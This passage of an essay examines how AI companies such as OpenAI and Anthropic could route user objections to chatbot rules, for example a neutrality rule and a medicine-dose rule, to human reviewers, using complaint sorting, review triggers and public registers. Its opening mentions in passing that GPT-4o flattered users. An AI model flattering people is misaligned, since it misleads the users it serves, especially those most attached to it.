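OpenAI may have had a better reason that it left out of the announcement. GPT-4o had flattered people, and the company could have argued that the model's warmth was bad for some of the users most attached to it. That argument would have angered many of them, but it would also have given Miriam, the invented user who thinks lonely people need encouragement, a claim she could try to refute, which would be more useful to her than a percentage.

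The campaigners' gains were not very secure either. On 11 March OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models their feedback had shaped. Until 3 April, however, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose (OpenAI help page, 2026). Evidently OpenAI was willing to let other considerations outweigh the daily count for some customers.

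### Results or reasons

Part of the disagreement is about facts. Someone who cares only about results should still want to hear objections if they contain information that ratings lack. Suppose one of the 50 patients points out that the leaflet for her medicine is already online, so the rule doesn't keep the dose from anyone who means harm. Or suppose a pharmacist replies that people often misread those leaflets, and that a conversation with a professional catches the mistake. Either comment could change a sensible person's mind about the rule, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings could not convey what it says. Complaints about bullet points rarely contain comparable information.

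How often objections contain such information therefore matters, and a company could estimate it by reading a sample of comments about its rules. If nearly all of them repeated Carol's complaint in other words, the case for pooling would be stronger than its critics allow.

Some disagreement would remain even if ratings and arguments led to the same behaviour. A defender of pooled feedback would say Ruth has everything she could want. She might answer that she told the company it was treating people unjustly, and it responded as if she had reported a headache. People differ about how much this matters, though many would care more when the subject is rights than when it is tone. Coyne also distinguishes between questions, assigning different roles for different ones.

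Critics would be unwise to base their case on user satisfaction, because people can feel heard when nobody has listened, as the students who spoke too late did, and can stay angry after receiving careful answers. If uptake is valuable for its own sake, it is valuable even when it makes the user no happier.

### What a private company owes

An American agency has to answer comments because it exercises public power, and courts can strike down its rules if it doesn't. OpenAI cannot fine anybody, its users agreed to terms that promise no reply, and they can switch to Claude or Gemini. Coyne thinks companies also have property rights in their models and a reputation that depends on what the models say. On this view, a chatbot's neutrality is the company's editorial line, and the company may ignore feedback about it just as a newspaper may ignore letters about its own.

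The comparison with a newspaper has three weaknesses. Switching helps only if another company has a different rule, so Ruth has no alternative if the major chatbots all decline to take sides on assisted dying. Switching also does not help people who never chose the chatbot, such as a patient whose carer relies on it. Finally, chatbots, unlike newspapers, hold private conversations with hundreds of millions of people, sometimes about their dying parents.

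These considerations make it desirable for a company to answer objections to its rules, but they do not clearly show that it owes anyone an answer. A stronger argument starts from the company's own statements. OpenAI lists public feedback among the things that prompt it to revise the Model Spec, and its chief executive has said that he wants to learn what users as a whole want. If OpenAI defended the neutrality rule simply as its own judgement, it could decline to discuss it and take the blame if the rule was bad. But if it says the rule is what users want, Ruth is entitled to ask how it found out, because she is a user and all it has from her is a thumbs-down.

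## Ways to bring user complaints to the people who write the rules

A company could keep training on feedback and still answer Ruth. It could use the same thumbs-downs and comments to find out which behaviour rules people object to and why, then pass those reasons to the people who can change the rules.

### Keeping objections out of the training data

When a user gives a thumbs-down, software could first compare the answer with the written rules. If the answer broke a rule or applied it badly, as with the student who wanted a one-sided debate speech, the complaint goes to training, because the user and the company want the same correction. If the answer followed the rules, the software checks the comment and the user's earlier messages for a claim that a rule is wrong. If it finds one, as in Ruth's case, the comment goes to a queue for policy review, and the developer leaves the rating out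 of the reward model's data. Other complaints, such as those about bullet points, still go to training.

When the software can't tell, it could ask the user a question, such as whether the model should also answer this way to someone with the opposite view. Carol, who is glad the model stays neutral when Dennis asks, would say yes, but Ruth would say no.

The full process is still a proposal, but OpenAI has tried something like the comparison with the rules. For its 2025 survey about the Model Spec, it built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranks answers by how well they follow the Spec. The company warns that the results depend on which model does the ranking, because the Spec's text leaves room for interpretation. Earlier training on human preferences probably also influenced how the ranker interpreted the rules. A sorter with the same weakness might classify an answer as breaking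 a rule because it is unpopular.

Sorting comments also risks discarding real objections. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used language models to clean up what participants in that survey had written about good and bad answers, removing entries that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". No chatbot could follow that instruction, so it was reasonable to drop it. But Ruth argues that being neutral means taking a position on one side, and a classifier could easily discard her comment as the same contradiction.

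Even an accurate sorter would make many mistakes, because objections to rules are probably rare. Suppose 100,000 people comment in a month and 1,000 of them object to a rule. A sorter that correctly flags 90% of the objections and wrongly flags 5% of everything else would send 5,850 comments to review, and only 900 of them (about 15%) would be objections. The 100 objections it missed would go to training.

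It is better for the sorter to flag too many comments than too few. A complaint about bullet points that ends up in the review queue wastes a minute of somebody's time, whereas an objection that ends up in the training data may change the model without anyone having read it. The company should also check for objections the sorter missed. Reading comments on answers that followed a disputed rule would work better than a random check, because a random 1,000 of the 94,150 comments that went to training would include only about one objection.

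Sorting also removes the small influence that Ruth's thumbs-down had on the model, though she could not direct that influence. She gains from sorting only if somebody reads the queue and can act on her complaint.

### Using ratings to decide when to look

Many people never write a comment, so a company also needs a way to notice objections from ratings alone. It could track the thumbs-downs on answers that followed each rule and open a review when they pass a threshold. The ratings would only trigger the review, and reviewers would read people's reasons to decide whether the rule should change.

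A threshold based on the overall rate of marked-down answers can miss a small group's complaints. In the earlier medicine-dose example, 950 people marked down 20% of the answers under the current rule, and the 50 patients marked down 90%, for an overall rate of 23.5%. If the company opened a review only when the overall rate rose by five percentage points, it would miss the patients' complaints.

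A better trigger would be the number of people who repeatedly mark down answers given under the same rule. For example, if all 1,000 people each rated five answers about medicines, the company could count those who marked down at least four.

| | Chance of marking down at least four of five | Expected number of people |
|---|---|---|
| The 950 | 0.7% | 6 |
| The 50 patients | 92% | 46 |

The company would expect to count about 52 people, compared with about 7 if the rule harmed nobody and everyone felt as the 950 do. A threshold of 20 would therefore detect the patients' problem and almost never trigger a review when there was no problem.

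This calculation treats a person's ratings as independent of each other, although some people mark down everything. The company should count only people who rate other kinds of answers normally. Software like Meta's filter for BlenderBot 3x could help find them.

The trigger is also a proposal, and its numbers are invented. A company would have to find suitable thresholds by trial and error, with little guidance. Frik and colleagues found no official standards for designing feedback tools that give organisations information they can act on.

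Once a review opens, reviewers can find the main arguments without reading every comment. If 1% of commenters make a particular argument, a random sample of 300 comments has a 95% chance of including it at least once. That is true whether there are 3,000 comments or 3 million. The sample would probably not include an argument that only one person made, so software should also pick out comments that resemble no others.

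An organised campaign could easily trigger a review, since that would take only 20 people. But reviewers would only read the campaign's reasons, whereas in training its ratings would change the model directly. A campaign could still waste reviewers' time by triggering a review every month. To prevent this, the company could refuse to reopen a question unless somebody brought a new argument or new evidence. An outsider should be able to check those refusals, because it is convenient for the company to conclude that a complaint contains nothing new.

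The people who complain are also unlikely to be typical users. This matters little when they supply an argument. If a medicine's leaflet is already online, that is true whoever points it out. It matters more when reviewers need to estimate how many people a rule harms, and most when those people have stopped using the chatbot and send no ratings, because a trigger can't detect them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) recommends scheduled opportunities to amend the rules and periodic reviews of recurring issues, which would not depend on anyone pressing a button. For the dose rule, reviewers could also ask a patients' association.

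### Turning a critique into a rule

Reviewers can learn from Ruth's sentence what is wrong with the neutrality rule, but not what should replace it. Researchers have built tools to help with that step. In *ConstitutionMaker* (2023), Petridis and colleagues at Google had people chat with a bot and praise, criticise or rewrite its answers. The tool turned each reaction into a principle and added it to the bot's instructions. In a study with 14 people, participants found this easier than writing the principles themselves. But they were customising a chatbot, so they did not have to agree on principles for everyone else.

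*PolicyCraft* (Kuo and colleagues, 2024) was designed for groups. Students in two university courses used it to propose course policies, discuss and vote on concrete cases, and revise the policies in response. They reached more agreement than students who used a version that didn't support working through cases.

Testing possible rules on specific cases would help reviewers assess Ruth's objection. They might begin with the rule "On a question of rights, the model should affirm the right". When they try it on assisted dying, they find that Dennis also claims a right, the right to life, and they can't tell from the rule whose claim the model should affirm. They could limit the rule to rights that the major human rights treaties expressly recognise. That would settle some questions, but none of those treaties mentions a right to assisted dying, so the model would stay neutral on the case Ruth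 started with, even though her objection had changed the rule. The reviewers could ask her whether she is satisfied with that result and whether she has a better definition of which rights count.

Both tools have had small tests, and neither test involved the rules of a chatbot that millions of people share.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI has tried the whole path from written reasons to changed rules, using paid-for attention from survey participants rather than complaints from users.

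The study recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. For every prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, and scored a list of criteria for a good answer. They could also add their own criteria.

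OpenAI then compared people's rankings with those of the Model Spec Ranker and found that the two agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The result on objectivity would count against Ruth if popularity decided the matter, but the participants were ranking answers and had not heard her argument.

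OpenAI tested two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, suggested changes, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the material and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported each one. The automated version could handle feedback from far more people, but the researcher noticed subtler points, for example that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

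An unpopular argument has a better chance with the researcher than with the automated version. The automated version judges a proposal by how well it matches people's rankings, so, as with pooled ratings, a good reason that only one person gives will rarely improve the match. A researcher can be persuaded by that reason, although OpenAI then checked the researcher's proposals against the crowd's reasons too.

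Staff reviewed the proposals internally, also considering safety policy, practical constraints and risks that the survey could not reveal. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the main decisions. OpenAI adopted a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because such content could be used to target individuals on a large scale. It deferred a change to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

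The decision on tailored political content shows the value of a review. Reviewers have reason to think about the effect of a million such messages, unlike someone who ranks four answers to one prompt. OpenAI also gave its reason, so people who wanted the change can argue that the risk is exaggerated or that other safeguards would deal with it.

However, the exercise gave participants limited power. OpenAI chose the prompts, so the 50 patients could not have raised the dose rule unless a prompt involved it. The company was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's order of authority. It also did not show participants its final proposals, and it concedes that it could only know whether it had understood them by asking them directly.

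A company could use complaints to decide what its next survey should ask. Users who complain choose their own subject, but they aren't selected to represent anyone else. A survey would let the company put those subjects to a varied group, instead of asking only the questions it came up with itself.

### What happened to the participants' reasons

In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues published about 15,000 criteria that participants had scored or written for 986 prompts. People had scored each criterion from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this). One version of the dataset keeps criteria that conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and the researchers say it often reflects the participants' dominant views.

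To score an answer with the full version, they add up the weights of the criteria it meets, where

weight of a criterion = average score × (number of people who scored it)^¼

The small exponent limits how much the number of people affects a criterion's weight. A criterion that one person wrote and scored at 10 has a weight of 10, the same as one that 16 people scored at 5 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Ruth's view could have some influence under this formula, though still as a weight and not as an argument.

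The researchers also tested how well the criteria predicted the choices of 982 people, most of whom had taken part in the original survey. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The criteria therefore capture some of what people care about but miss a good deal of it.

People can read and dispute written criteria, which is their main advantage over thumbs ratings. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the short list of criteria, the model should keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions, but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The researchers' process, which combined language models with human review, treated these criteria as compatible. Many people would disagree. Ruth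 and the developer are arguing about a similar question, whether a model can affirm one side of a moral issue and remain neutral.

### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic has relied more on people it invites. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people outside the company reviewed Claude's constitution, including a California judge, a Vatican official and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic Is Asking Religious Leaders About AI Consciousness*, the company has also spent months consulting religious scholars and philosophers. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* says that Anthropic asked earlier Claude models for their views.

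Reviewers like these can examine an argument in more depth than survey participants, and a philosopher would probably recognise Ruth's objection immediately. But they are less likely to know what it is like to need a dose at night when no pharmacy is open.

Anthropic also experimented with public input in 2023, when it worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, on *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 Americans voted on principles for a chatbot and could propose their own. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on a constitution based on the results. Participants had more control over the subjects than those in OpenAI's survey, but a principle still needed wide support to be included.

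Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises that the 2026 constitution explains its reasoning, which should make it easier to criticise than a bare list of rules. Askell and colleagues also promise that the company will be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the document, for example in system cards. That promise helps people who complain that Claude broke a rule.

At a Harvard event in September 2026, Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, suggested a competition that would help the same people. Entrants would look for cases in which Claude violates its constitution, so that the company could refine its guidance. Ruth's complaint would not qualify, because the model that annoyed her was following its rule. A prize for the best argument against a rule would suit her better.

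In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi quotes the constitution's prediction that parts of it may later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong", and notes Anthropic's stated intention to revise it. He would like Anthropic to promise to consult Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to say publicly if it overrides either of them. Anthropic could extend the same promise to its outside reviewers, so that the public would learn which objections it had heard and rejected.

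### Publishing the objection and the answer

A company could consider Ruth's argument with great care and still leave her unable to tell that it had. It could solve this with a public register that records each serious objection, the decision and the reasons. An entry for the dose rule might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Objection | The leaflet is already online, so refusing to state the dose protects nobody and harms people who manage an illness at home |
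| Argument for the rule | Pharmacists report that people often misread leaflets |
| Decision | State the leaflet dose with a warning, except for medicines where a small mistake is dangerous |
| Reason | The exception covers most of the harm that the pharmacists described |
| What would reopen the question | Evidence of more dosing mistakes after the change |
| Who decided, and next review | A named group of staff; in one year |

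An entry like this gives the losing side something definite to challenge, such as the claim about most of the harm.

Abiri proposes a similar register for AI systems that exercise power over the public, with short published deadlines and a duty to respond to substantial points. People could also petition to change the rules. Abiri argues that institutions should use individual challenges when they write rules, so that a successful appeal corrects the rule as well as the decision. These proposals are based on law and on research into why people accept authority. OpenAI came closest in practice when it published which changes it had and had not adopted after its survey, but that was a single exercise on subjects the company chose.

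A register has some drawbacks. The company may have reasons that it can't safely publish, such as details of how people have used dosage information to poison someone. It could record that it is withholding a reason and show the reason to an outside reviewer. Publishing can also make a bad rule look respectable. Abiri cites a study in China which found that orderly legal forms made people see even online censorship as more legitimate. A page of courteous, well-organised replies might have the same effect.

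### When a review is only theatre

Abiri gives three conditions that a second review must meet to be more than a formality. The company must not control which cases the reviewers can hear. The reviewers must have a guaranteed right to see the relevant records. The public must be able to follow a decision through to a remedy or a changed rule.

By this test, OpenAI's survey did fairly well on records, because the company published the participants' responses for anyone to analyse. It partly succeeded on visible results. It failed on control, because OpenAI chose the subjects and its staff made the decisions.

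An outside body would not automatically do better. Meta set up its Oversight Board to review the company's decisions about what people may post. Abiri reports that prominent bodies of this kind have made platforms more transparent, but that dependence on the companies can limit the bodies' independence, access to data and the effect of their rulings.

A private company may reasonably refuse to let outsiders write its rules. Zittrain noted at the Harvard event that Anthropic has been open about its constitution not coming from the people it affects. But reviewers can have useful powers without making the final decision. They could require the people responsible for a rule to decide on an objection by a fixed date and publish their reasons. They could also keep the disputed ratings out of training until that decision, so that the model does not learn to depart from the rule or to defend it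 more appealingly in the meantime.

Reviewers would also need to check the model after they change a rule, because new wording has little effect if the training reward still favours the old behaviour. The 50 patients, for example, could persuade reviewers to change the rule about doses and still get refusals. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, and reviewers could add scenarios for each changed rule.
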